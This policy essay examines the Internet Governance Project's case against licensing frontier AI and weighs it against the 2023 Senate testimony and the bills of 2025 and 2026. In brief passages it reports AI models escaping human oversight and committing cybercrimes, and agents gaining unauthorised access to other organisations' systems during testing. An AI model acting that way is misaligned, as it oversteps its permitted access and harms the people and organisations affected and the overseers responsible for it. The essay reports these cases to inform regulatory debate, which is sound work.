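# The Internet Governance Project's Opposition to Licensing Frontier AI Models

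## The licensing proposals and the case for them

The Internet Governance Project (IGP) is a research and policy group at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy there, founded it with colleagues in 2004, when he taught at Syracuse University, and still leads it. It is separate from Columbia University's Institute of Global Politics, which uses the same initials. The group mainly studies control of the internet's naming and addressing systems, and how much of that control national governments should have. Mueller became known for *Ruling the Root* (2002), a study of the fight over the domain name system, and has long favoured governance by non-state institutions. He objects to AI licensing because he thinks government should regulate particular uses of AI where they do harm, not decide which models people may build or release.

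A licensing regime requires developers to get government permission to build or release certain AI models, and the government can refuse or withdraw that permission. The proposals concern frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability at a given time. The idea became widely known in the United States on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed it to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its frontier model at the time, two months earlier.

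### What Altman asked for

The transcript, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), shows that the proposal became firmer as senators asked about it. In his opening statement, Altman said only that the government "might consider" combining licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities. Senator Lindsey Graham then noted that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. He asked whether AI tools should also need a licence, and whether the agency issuing it should be able to take it away. Altman said yes to both.

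When Senator John Kennedy asked for specifics, Altman proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. Before deployment, models would have to pass set tests for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to copy themselves and escape onto outside computers. Experts independent of both the company and the agency would audit the results.

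Deciding which models should need a licence was harder. Altman told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest threshold to set would be an amount of computing power, which regulators would have to adjust as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and suggested two capabilities offhand, the ability to manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour and the ability to help create novel biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for the approach to artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that match people across most kinds of intellectual work, and not for the models of 2023.

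Altman said the regulatory pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, while start-ups, independent researchers and open-source projects should work under "a different framework". He said a smaller model could still cause great harm, and its makers would still have to comply with some rules. He also warned that a new agency could slow American industry so much that China pulled ahead, or burden small firms with costs that only a company like his could bear.

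Altman was more careful in writing. His *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), the written statement for the same hearing, suggested "licensing or registration" above the threshold, which leaves open a much weaker rule than the one he accepted from Graham. In his *Questions for the Record* (2023), the written answers he sent in June, he supported registration, disclosure and licensing together for future models likely to be more capable than those already shown to be safe. Licensees might have to assess risks before deployment and adopt state-of-the-art security. He listed the definition of a covered model and the protection of smaller firms as open questions, but a licensing law has to settle both before anyone knows whom it binds.

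Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, disagreed at the same hearing. She asked Congress for "precision regulation", by which she meant rules for specific uses of AI rather than for the technology itself, strictest where the risk to people is greatest. When Graham asked whether there should be a new agency, she answered "I don't think so", though she accepted that some tools might need a licence. But she later agreed with Senator Cory Booker that she could imagine a need for a specialised monitoring agency. Her position was the closest to Mueller's that the subcommittee heard that day.

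Senator Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, doubted that an agency was the answer because agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they oversee. He asked why injured people should not be allowed to sue instead. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who favoured an agency, also warned that heavy rules might only keep small firms out.

### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

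Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the hearing, also had doubts about regulatory agencies. He told the witnesses that for every success in government regulation one could think of five failures, and that the companies would "run circles around" a new regulator that lacked scientific expertise. Even so, on 8 September 2023 he and Hawley announced a Bipartisan Framework for a U.S. AI Act, which listed licensing first.

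Under the framework, developers of sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. To hold a licence, they would have to run programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting. The oversight body could audit applicants, and its staff would work under strict conflict-of-interest rules, which at least formally address Hawley's worry about capture. The framework also keeps Hawley's other idea by letting people sue over AI harms and denying AI companies the immunity that Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act gives to internet platforms.

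This was broader than what Altman had described. It covered models of GPT-4's class immediately and some specialised systems because of how they were used, so it combined Altman's approach with IBM's. It was only an outline, and like Altman's testimony, it contained no statutory language that a court or company could apply. In September 2025 the two senators introduced a bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers of advanced systems from deploying them without taking part in a federal testing programme. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI legislation, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

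### How a licence would work

Nobody in 2023 wrote out the procedure from start to finish. The hearing and the later bills supply enough parts to put one together.

1. **Threshold.** A developer has to know whether the rule covers its model. A House bill of July 2026 gives an example: the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later substantial modifications, and sets higher tiers by a company's spending on AI over three years. A firm can estimate its operations before training starts. But operations measure effort, and a more efficient algorithm can produce an equally dangerous model below the line.
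2. **Application.** The developer submits evidence about the model and its safeguards. Marcus took the Food and Drug Administration as his pattern: the applicant makes a safety case, arguing that the benefits outweigh the harms, and outside scientists review it. The burden of proof lies with the company.
3. **Evaluation.** Government staff, or private auditors whom the government accredits, test the model for dangerous capabilities and try to defeat its safeguards.
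4. **Decision.** The agency approves, refuses, or approves with conditions, such as tighter security or a limited release. Until it answers, the model stays unreleased. There may be an earlier decision too, since Altman told Hawley that a model should meet safety standards before training.
5. **Monitoring.** The developer reports incidents and newly found capabilities, and the agency watches how people use the model. Marcus wanted this as much as the review beforehand.
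6. **Withdrawal.** If the developer breaks its conditions or a new danger appears, the agency revokes the licence. For a model that runs on the company's own servers, revocation can end access within hours. For an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, the copies remain in circulation.

The fourth step distinguishes licensing from registration, disclosure and liability. Under registration, the government learns that a model exists and who is building it. Disclosure goes further by obliging the developer to publish or hand over test results and safety plans, but once it has done so, the developer may release the model whatever those documents contain. Under liability, a court makes the developer pay after harm has occurred. Liability needs no agency and no forecast of which models are dangerous, and it gives firms more reason to take care the more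 damage they might do. It works badly when the damage exceeds a company's assets or when nobody can trace it to a particular model.

A government power to block releases falls short of a licence, though the two are easily confused. Under a blocking power, the developer does not need to ask permission, so the model is released unless the agency acts. The difference might be slight if the agency has enough staff to test every model in advance. An overstretched agency, however, would delay models under a licence that it would let through under a blocking power.

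### The safety case for approval before release

*Frontier AI Regulation*, published in July 2023, seven weeks after the hearing, made the fullest argument for regulating the models themselves. It was written by Markus Anderljung, Joslyn Barnhart, Anton Korinek and 21 others, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. It argues that three features of frontier models make after-the-fact regulation risky.

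One argument for licensing is that dangerous capabilities can arrive unexpectedly. Developers can forecast fairly well how much better a larger model will be at predicting text, its basic training task, but they are much worse at forecasting which practical skills will come with the improvement. Some skills surface only after release, when users find better ways of prompting the model, train it further or connect it to other software. A regulator therefore cannot judge a model from its design, and somebody has to test the finished model.

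*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), by Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo, disputes part of this. It showed that many apparent leaps in ability come from all-or-nothing scoring. When scoring gives partial credit, the same models improve smoothly. This is good reason to doubt that abilities appear suddenly, and it suggests that better measurement could give more warning. It does less to weaken the case for testing, because some dangers are themselves all-or-nothing, such as whether instructions for making a pathogen work.

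Anderljung and colleagues' second point is that companies train models to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding wordings that get around this safeguard. Altman reported in his written testimony that GPT-4 refused disallowed requests more than 99% of the time. Even a failure rate below 1% produces many failures across millions of users, and a determined attacker can keep trying until one attempt succeeds.

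The last point is that capabilities spread. A developer may publish a model's parameters, a thief may copy them, or a competitor may reproduce the work at lower cost a year later. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week the parameters were on public file-sharing networks, from which no regulator could have recalled them.

Together, these points favor intervening before release, which may be the last time anyone can stop a dangerous model with modest effort. The people most exposed to a mistake also have no say in the developer's decision. Senator Hirono put another argument to IBM's witness against relying only on rules for uses: the same tool will write a joke or help with election fraud, depending on who asks. A general-purpose model therefore has no fixed use for a regulator to classify when it is released.

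Anderljung and colleagues firmly supported mandatory, enforceable standards, but their support for licensing was conditional, much as Altman's had been with Hirono. It is therefore a stretch to cite them as simply calling for licences. They recommended three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and a mechanism for making developers comply. Licensing is one option for the third, alongside a supervisory authority that could punish violations. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate, and they warned that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the risk. They also noted that not every author endorsed every claim.

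By 2026 advocates were saying that the condition had been met. On 16 September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) wrote to Senate leaders with the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Consumer Reports and others. They cited incidents that summer involving groups of AI agents, whistleblowers' accounts, and models that had escaped human oversight and committed cybercrimes. They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, but did not explicitly ask for licences.

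The incidents also show a gap in the 2023 proposals as most people understood them. Some of the loss-of-control incidents in the letter involved unreleased models, which a licence to release would not have covered. A company can do a great deal with a model it never sells, so the signatories wanted more examination of models before deployment inside a company as well as outside it. That is a larger intrusion than Altman described to Graham.

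### Altman's reversal and the bills of 2026

Altman had changed his position by then. On 8 May 2025 he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for American leadership. He asked for a single "light touch" federal framework instead of fifty sets of state rules. His 2023 caveat that licensing was for later, stronger systems does not explain the change, since the models of 2025 were well beyond GPT-4. Losing ground to China, one of the dangers he had listed for Senator Welch in 2023, had become the main consideration. The federal government had moved in the same direction. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), contrasts OpenAI's open support for licensing in 2023 with a later federal government that worried about overregulation and opposed the states'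 attempts to regulate frontier AI.

Congress returned to the subject on 23 July 2026, when Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill did include licensing, though for the outside organisations that verify developers' work, according to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong. Developers would publish safety frameworks and report incidents, and the Secretary of Commerce could issue emergency orders suspending or restricting a model, including one used only inside the company. The bill would also have stopped states from passing new laws on several of the same subjects.

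*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three newer proposals that were under discussion by early December. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Form, early December 2026 | Must a developer get approval before release? | Who tests the model |
|---|---|---|---|
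| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Senate bill | Yes | Independent verification organisations |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Discussion draft | It must meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary can block release | Government evaluators inside the company |
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Revised bill | No, though the government can block a dangerous model | Independent verification organisations |

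Only MONITOR is plainly a licensing regime. Hashim and colleagues call it one and say it would in effect make formal what the Trump administration already does. They nonetheless rate SAFE the strongest of the three. Its evaluators would test models before both internal and external use, which closes the gap the September letter pointed to, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could also limit how fast a company's models gain in capability. Whether SAFE counts as licensing depends on the default at the fourth step above. It is in effect a licensing regime if a developer has to wait for the evaluators' verdict, but if the Secretary has to step in to stop a release, SAFE instead gives the Secretary a well-informed power to block it.

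None of these proposals is law. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists the original bill, H.R. 9925, as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) came out on 19 November, and Maloy is still SAFE's only Republican backer. Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December in a release carried by Targeted News Service. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress under Democratic control. If SAFE passed as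 drafted, the Secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

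## The Internet Governance Project's case for regulating uses rather than models

IGP does not seem to have responded directly in 2023 to Altman or to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework. Its case against licensing comes from later texts, mainly a journal article, a paper on artificial general intelligence, a review of a Californian report and two posts from 2026. Mueller aimed most of his arguments at other proposals, such as a worldwide pause in AI development, so applying them to licences takes some inference.

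### "AI" as distributed computing

Mueller made his broadest argument in a 2025 article in *Telecommunications Policy*. He argues that the term "AI" covers many different machine-learning applications rather than a single technology, and that all of them run on a worldwide system of computing devices, networks, data and software, which he calls the digital ecosystem. In the conference version of the article, *Rethinking AI Governance*, Mueller (2024) went further and rejected "AI" as a useful name for anything a government might govern. He traced machine learning back to the computing of the 1940s and argued that every problem people now blame on AI had already come up as the internet grew.

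A model's capability depends on the chips that train it, the data it learns from, the software that does the training, and the networks that join thousands of processors together. If a government tries to limit capability by restricting only one of these, developers can partly make up the loss with the others. Mueller therefore thinks that real authority over what models can do, whatever anyone uses them for, requires control of all four, which he calls "total control of distributed computing". He proposes application-specific regulation instead, meaning rules for particular uses such as flight control or lending.

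The article maps five recent proposals to govern AI onto the four elements. The Internet Governance Project reprinted the article's passage on a moratorium in June 2026, after Anthropic had said the world should have the option of pausing frontier development. According to the passage, a moratorium would require every government and computer firm to comply. Whoever was ahead would have reason to cheat, and nobody could enforce the agreement against a large state. A pause that did work would do so through surveillance of computing everywhere.

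Neither version's abstract mentions licensing, which, unlike a moratorium, one country can run alone. The United States could require OpenAI and Google to get permission before releasing a model, and it would need neither an agreement with China nor control of all data and software. Supporters of regulation through computing power also argue that chips are physical objects and very few companies make the advanced ones, so a government can regulate AI through hardware alone.

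Compute governance may be becoming less effective. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), from the technical governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, examines new algorithms that could let developers train frontier models on scattered hardware instead of in one large data centre. A developer could spread out its machines to avoid registration. Regulators would then have to monitor ever smaller collections of chips, the kind of expansion Mueller predicts.

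The strength of this objection depends on how many developers can evade licensing before it fails at its purpose. A few evaders do little damage if the aim is to make a handful of well-known companies submit their models for testing, so the four-element argument mostly fails against that kind of licensing. But if the aim is to stop anyone anywhere from building a dangerous model, "total control" is only a slight exaggeration.

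### The extinction argument

Altman told Senator Hirono that licensing was meant for AI as it approached artificial general intelligence (AGI). Mueller's paper "The Myth of AGI" attacks that premise. The Internet Governance Project's *Did AGI Write This Paper* (2024) describes it as a systematic evaluation of the logic behind fears of AGI that attacks three linked fallacies. The first is that a machine could have a general intelligence like a person's. The second is anthropomorphism, meaning here the belief that machines have goals and a will to survive. The third is that superior calculation would make such a machine all-powerful.

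If Mueller is right, licensing loses its most dramatic justification. The other safety concerns remain, because a model can help someone make a pathogen without having goals of its own. Computer worms have copied themselves since the 1980s, so the self-copying that Altman wanted regulators to test for does not require a mind either. Mueller needs a separate argument about misuse and malfunction to answer these concerns, and he gave one in his review of the Californian report.

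### SB 1047 and the California report

The report grew out of Governor Gavin Newsom's September 2024 veto of SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. Mueller describes the bill as creating a state "Board of Frontier Models" to regulate models and computing, out of fear that AI could spin out of control. This description overstates the power the board would have had.

*SB 1047* would at first have applied to models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers would have had to write safety and security protocols before training began and include a means of shutting the model down. Before release, they would have had to assess the model's risks and put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. The bill would have prohibited the release of any model that posed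 an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It would also have let the state's Attorney General sue violators and protected employees who reported them from retaliation.

The board would have had nine members. According to Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, it would have approved regulations on thresholds and auditing, due by January 2027, and guidance on preventing critical harms. Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in his *Guide to SB 1047* that the guidance was not mandatory. Developers would not have needed the board's approval to release a model, so SB 1047 was not a licensing regime. Each company would have judged its own model and answered for that judgment in court. But the bill did regulate models rather than uses, so Mueller's objection to that approach still applies.

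After the veto, Newsom asked researchers at Stanford, Berkeley and the Carnegie Endowment for advice, and they published a draft in March 2025. The draft urged lawmakers to bring more transparency to how companies make and run AI models, CalMatters reported. Mueller reviewed it for the Internet Governance Project because he thought it was a useful guide to conventional wisdom about AI governance.

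His first complaint was that the draft misidentified the source of the danger. Malware, voice cloning and attacks through software suppliers are old problems, he wrote, and machine learning makes some of them cheaper to carry out but also provides defences. Some kinds of discrimination are illegal whether or not a computer is involved. An error in a flight control system could kill hundreds of people, so the standards that prevent it have to suit flight control. A general rule for all models would not do that, because the harm depends on the context in which someone uses the model.

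Mueller did praise the draft for telling policymakers to focus on marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools make possible. If a search engine gives a criminal the same help, blocking the model achieves little. He also welcomed its support for a legal safe harbour for outside researchers who test models for flaws, since companies' terms of service often forbid such work. So he accepts testing but objects to giving a government authority over a model's release based on the results.

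However, his summary of the harms was selective. He wrote that none of them was really catastrophic, and under malicious use he listed sexual abuse imagery, cloned voices, other deception and ordinary malware. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, the final version by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), also lists biological and chemical attacks. These are the hardest cases for his approach, because a person asking for help with a weapon is not working in a regulated industry.

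Bommasani and colleagues kept the marginal-risk test but thought the evidence had grown in the three months since the draft. They reported that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, and Anthropic had added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. All of this concerned what models could do in tests, not harm that anyone had used them to cause, and much of it came from the companies. But nobody can measure the marginal risk of a rare catastrophe by waiting for cases, so test results are the main evidence a regulator will have.

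### Anticipatory governance and the internet of 1975

Mueller directed most of his criticism at anticipatory governance, which means regulating a technology on the basis of predictions, before its harms have appeared. The draft had supported this approach by citing a "missed opportunity to secure the internet" in the mid-1970s, and gave the Morris worm as a disaster that foresight could have prevented. Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released the self-copying program in November 1988, and it disabled thousands of the computers then on the internet.

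Mueller is clearly right about the dates. In 1975 the Internet Protocol was still six years from being defined, and public access was about fifteen years away. The draft claimed that researchers had identified the weaknesses behind the worm "decades earlier", which would put the discovery around 1968, before the internet existed. Its evidence was a 1976 article on 339 computer-related crimes, but the article blamed the complexity and disorganisation of operating systems. Mueller wrote that, by this reasoning, regulators would also have had to take charge of operating systems and perhaps computer manufacture.

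He then imagined officials trying to anticipate the internet's problems when the Bell telephone monopoly was intact and personal computers did not exist. He thought they would have guessed wrong about most of the problems, and that most of their remedies would have failed even where they guessed right. He pointed to the OSI protocols, an official international effort to design an open data network, which lost to software that the internet's engineers already had working. He also thought central control over the internet's development would have let telephone companies and other established interests protect themselves.

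The draft could have made a better point than the one it made. One way the worm got into computers was through a program that did not check the length of its input, which let an attacker overwrite the computer's memory. James Anderson had described that kind of flaw in a study for the US Air Force in 1972, sixteen years before the worm, so engineers knew about an important weakness early on. But the weakness was in the software on individual machines, and nobody could tell from it which network to build or what rule would have helped.

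The final report kept the internet as one of its three main historical cases. Bommasani and colleagues concluded from it that early technical decisions create path dependence and become hard to reverse, so policymakers should build safety into them. Mueller also believes in path dependence but draws the opposite lesson, that a rule made in ignorance will bind people who later know better. Both can be true, and the choice between them depends on whether a bad rule or a bad release is harder to undo. For an open-weight model, the release is plainly harder to undo.

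Mueller was also a little unfair to a sentence in the draft about how waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. He treated it as the draft's argument for acting early. In the final version, it is half of a dilemma quoted from an international scientific report on AI safety, and the other half warns that early measures might prove ineffective or unnecessary. The final version responds to the dilemma by recommending ways to produce better evidence, such as incident reporting.

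Licensing would require much less foresight than securing the internet in 1975, because an agency reviewing a finished model can test it directly. Mueller allows for anticipatory action over three or four years at most, and a pre-release review mainly concerns the months after release. The OSI comparison is also loose, because the OSI committees tried to design a technology, whereas a licensing agency would examine one built by others.

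His objection does apply to the parts of a regime that legislators have to write in advance. A threshold of 10²⁶ operations, for example, is a prediction about which models will be dangerous. That is a good reason to make thresholds easy to change, but it does not show that testing a model beforehand is futile.

### Uses that no sector regulator covers

Application-specific regulation works best where a regulator already exists. An aviation authority can refuse to certify an autopilot whatever software it contains, and a banking regulator can punish a discriminatory lender. A general-purpose model, however, may have thousands of uses, and no regulator oversees many of them. If someone asks a chatbot to find a flaw in a water company's software, no sector regulator will have reviewed the chatbot beforehand, and the courts can punish that person only afterwards, if the police can identify them.

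Models that act on their own widen the gap. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, which argues for slowing AI development, reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during testing, and that Google revealed Gemini had hacked three companies in May, also during testing. It also says OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into a nonpublic Australian government Medicare portal. The testing cases involved no application in Mueller's sense, because the developers had not put the models to any use outside their own tests.

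He could reply that hacking laws and lawsuits apply to AI companies as they do to anyone else. That may be enough for damages, but criminal hacking laws fit less well because they mostly cover people who break in on purpose. A licence to release would also not have caught any break-in during pre-release testing, which is the same gap that the September letter to Senate leaders exposed.

Critics can oppose licensing without accepting Mueller's alternative. *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), a Brookings commentary, called licensing impractical and anti-competitive but recommended technical and behavioural standards for AI tools and a dedicated regulator to enforce them. Such a regulator could cover the uses outside existing agencies' remits without approving each model.

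### Marginal risk after Mythos

In March 2025 Mueller wrote that there was no evidence frontier models had been a "game-changer" in malware, voice cloning and similar misuse. That claim is now out of date for software vulnerabilities, and much of the evidence against it comes from IGP's own writing.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it decided not to release generally. According to the Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026), Mythos found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in testing, some in very thoroughly checked software. The post gives Anthropic's figures for the cost:

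| Task | What Mythos found or did | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Scan of OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security | Several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs; under $50 for the run that found a critical bug |
| Scan of FFmpeg, a widely used video program | A 16-year-old flaw that automated tools had hit five million times without noticing | $10,000 |
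| Turning a known Linux flaw into a working attack | Full control of the machine in under a day, a job that takes skilled people days to weeks | Under $2,000 |

These figures are directly relevant to marginal risk because they compare the model with the tools and people that did the job before. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos could carry out multi-stage attacks, though so far only against small, weakly defended systems. Witnesses told a congressional hearing in June that criminals were already using AI to develop attacks on previously unknown flaws, according to New Kerala's *AI Cyber Risks and China Concerns Dominate Heated US Congressional Hearing* (2026).

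In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic would not release the details behind its figures. If he is right, keeping Mythos from the public did little good, because attackers could use other models. But several models would then have this ability, which hardly supports the claim that frontier models have changed nothing. Marginal risk depends heavily on the baseline. A regulator who compares each new model only with last month's will find a small step every time, even when the steps add up to a large change since 2023.

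The Internet Governance Project (IGP) accepted that AI capability had changed but favoured a different policy. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to twelve partner organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than forty others that maintain critical software, so that they could repair their systems first. IGP argues that finding flaws has become easy and that the scarce resource is now the human judgment needed to check repairs. It cites tests by Team Atlanta, a group of academic and industry researchers, in which AI agents wrote patches for 63 real software crashes. The best agents produced correct patches about 71% of the time, up from 52% a year earlier. Around 20% of their patches passed every automated check but were wrong. Fewer than 1% of the vulnerabilities Mythos had found had been patched when the post appeared.

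On this account, the remedy is for organisations that know their own code to get better at repairing it, which requires no government permission. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports similar advice from the US National Academies, which called for stronger security practices and better software across society. Stronger defences protect people against every model, including those built abroad or released by someone who ignores the rules. This is probably IGP's strongest practical argument, at least for cyberattacks. It applies poorly to biological weapons, because human vulnerability to disease can't be fixed in a few weeks.

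The Glasswing post partly conflicts with Mueller's earlier position. He had mocked the idea of sudden leaps in capability, but the post describes a "capability discontinuity" that existing markets had not had time to absorb. It also accepts that restricting access to a model made sense for the moment, even though this regulates the model rather than a particular use. Accepting the restriction is still consistent with IGP's general outlook because a private company made the decision, though the post expresses concern that Anthropic had become discoverer, coordinator and gatekeeper all at once.

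By June 2026 the Internet Governance Project (IGP) had conceded that Claude's ability to find vulnerabilities posed "real cybersecurity risks". It said these risks affected every software user, not only the government, and that treating AI as a weapon was more dangerous. The group still preferred a private, temporary arrangement like Glasswing to state control. But Anthropic expected other developers to match Mythos within six to eighteen months, and IGP itself wrote that the arrangement would become untenable once they did. A licensing agency would face much the same difficulty if one of those developers published its model's parameters.

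## Effects on incumbents and open models

Mueller objects to central authority over technology partly because of who would gain from it. In his review of the Californian draft for the Internet Governance Project, he called such authority "a recipe for clunky tech and preserving the status quo", and gave the telephone companies of the 1970s as an example. In his conference paper, he argued that restrictions across the digital ecosystem would mean losing open competition, among other things. He also warned that some proposals would centralise power so heavily that they could backfire on the people who made them.

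The Internet Governance Project's *OpenAI's Manifesto* (March 2025) attacked a filing in which OpenAI urged the Trump administration to ban Chinese-made models in the countries that US export rules treated most favourably. OpenAI's main target was DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose model anyone can download and modify. IGP wrote that OpenAI wanted to become a "national champion, promoted and protected by the state", and disputed its claim that the Chinese government subsidised DeepSeek.

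A licensing agency could keep a competitor's model off the market, much as a ban on foreign models would, and companies would have the same reasons to lobby it. Two months after IGP's post, Altman told the Senate that requiring approval before release would be disastrous. OpenAI was opposing approval for its own models while asking the government to exclude a rival's. This supports IGP's suspicion of the company's motives, but it fits less well with the theory that OpenAI wanted licensing as a barrier to entry, since the company dropped the idea just as competition was getting stronger.

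Other critics had made that accusation directly in May 2023. Vice's *OpenAI Tells Congress the U.S. Should Create AI ‘Licenses’* quoted Mark Riedl, a Georgia Tech computing professor who is not part of IGP. He worried that OpenAI and Google could use licensing to slow down competitors who lacked the money and lawyers to comply. He also warned that if people came to believe that only AI companies knew enough to write the rules, the result could be regulatory capture, in which a regulator favors the firms it oversees.

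Broadband Breakfast's *Experts Debate Artificial Intelligence Licensing Legislation* (2023) covered an event held in Washington the following week. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute said that a licensing threshold determines which developers may take part, and that small start-ups would suffer most. Aalok Mehta, OpenAI's head of US public policy, defended licensing as a way to make developers adopt safety practices and let outsiders validate them.

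Kapoor and Narayanan argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* (2023) that restricting advanced models to licensed companies would not work and would benefit only incumbents. These claims are in some tension, because a rule that keeps competitors out must be working to some extent. But licensing could still reduce competition without much reducing risk if it stopped law-abiding start-ups, which need customers and investors, but not people who downloaded a model and ignored the law.

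### Costs, delay and influence

Part of the cost of a licence is the same for every applicant. A developer needs lawyers, a written safety case and outside testers whether it has millions of customers or none. The figures below are invented for illustration and assume these costs come to $5 million.

| Illustrative project | Project cost | What the licence adds |
|---|---|---|
| Large developer | $1 billion | 0.5% |
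| Mid-sized developer | $100 million | 5% |
| The mid-sized project repeated four years later, with computing at a quarter of the price | $25 million | 20% |
| Small developer | $20 million | 25% |

Small developers would pay nothing if the licence applied only to projects costing $100 million or more. This is roughly what Altman had in mind when he asked for a lighter framework for start-ups, and it addresses much of Cavello's worry. But the firms most likely to threaten OpenAI or Google are those just large enough to build a comparable model, and the threshold would not exempt them. An extra 5% would be a nuisance to them but probably not a barrier, so fixed costs alone are a weak argument against a licence with a high threshold.

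A threshold set as a fixed number of computing operations covers more developers as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a training run at the threshold costs $100 million and the price of computing halves every two years. Four years later the same run costs $25 million, so many more developers can afford it, and the same licence takes a larger share of their budgets. A threshold fixed in dollars has the opposite problem, because each year a developer can build a more powerful model without reaching it. SB 1047 covered only models that exceeded both kinds of threshold, so cheaper computing would gradually have let models of a given size fall outside the bill.

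Better algorithms also make it harder to set a size threshold for licensing. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a Stanford analysis of four kinds of AI regulation, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues pointed out that small models keep improving. Regulators who use size as a measure of capability may therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, which would extend licensing to the small developers it was meant to spare. Guha and colleagues also doubted that the number of models needing a licence would stay constant, and thought the applications could overwhelm an agency.

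Delay could hurt a new competitor more than the fees would. A large developer can keep selling its last approved model while it waits, but a start-up with one product has to pay its staff before it can sell anything. Guha and colleagues report that the Food and Drug Administration took a median of 2.8 years to review new drugs between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 its standard reviews took 10.1 months, though researchers suspected that the agency had saved time by relying on weaker evidence.

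AI reviews could be much shorter. According to the Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026), a voluntary federal programme created in June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days with a frontier model before the developer shares it with other trusted partners, down from 90 days in an earlier plan. But developers update their models often, and a licensing law would have to specify how large an update must be to require a new application. Even if each review took only 30 days, a company that released a major update every quarter would have one under review for about a third of the year.

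The agency would also need standards for judging models, which Guha and colleagues consider exceptionally hard to write for general-purpose models. A crash test imitates real car accidents, but nobody knows all the uses of a model like GPT-4 when its training ends. A regulator without a settled test of its own would tend to borrow from companies that have spent years developing tests, and those tests are likely to suit the companies' own models and safeguards. It would also have to hire from the same companies, because few other people have worked on frontier models. Even without corruption, the agency could come to see safety much as OpenAI or Google does.

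Guha and colleagues concluded that licensing is particularly susceptible to capture, but their evidence comes from other industries. They cite research linking lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state would license health-care occupations, and a finding that novel high-risk medical devices faced meaningful competition only from established manufacturers. They also cite a median cost of $985 million to bring a new drug to market, but this is a poor guide to the cost of a licence because it includes research and clinical trials, including failed trials. Studies also found that health services improved after states began to license the people providing them. An AI licence would probably favour incumbents somewhat, but nobody has good evidence of how much.

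### Open weights under a licence

Licensing is a poor fit for open-weight models, partly because revoking a licence does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

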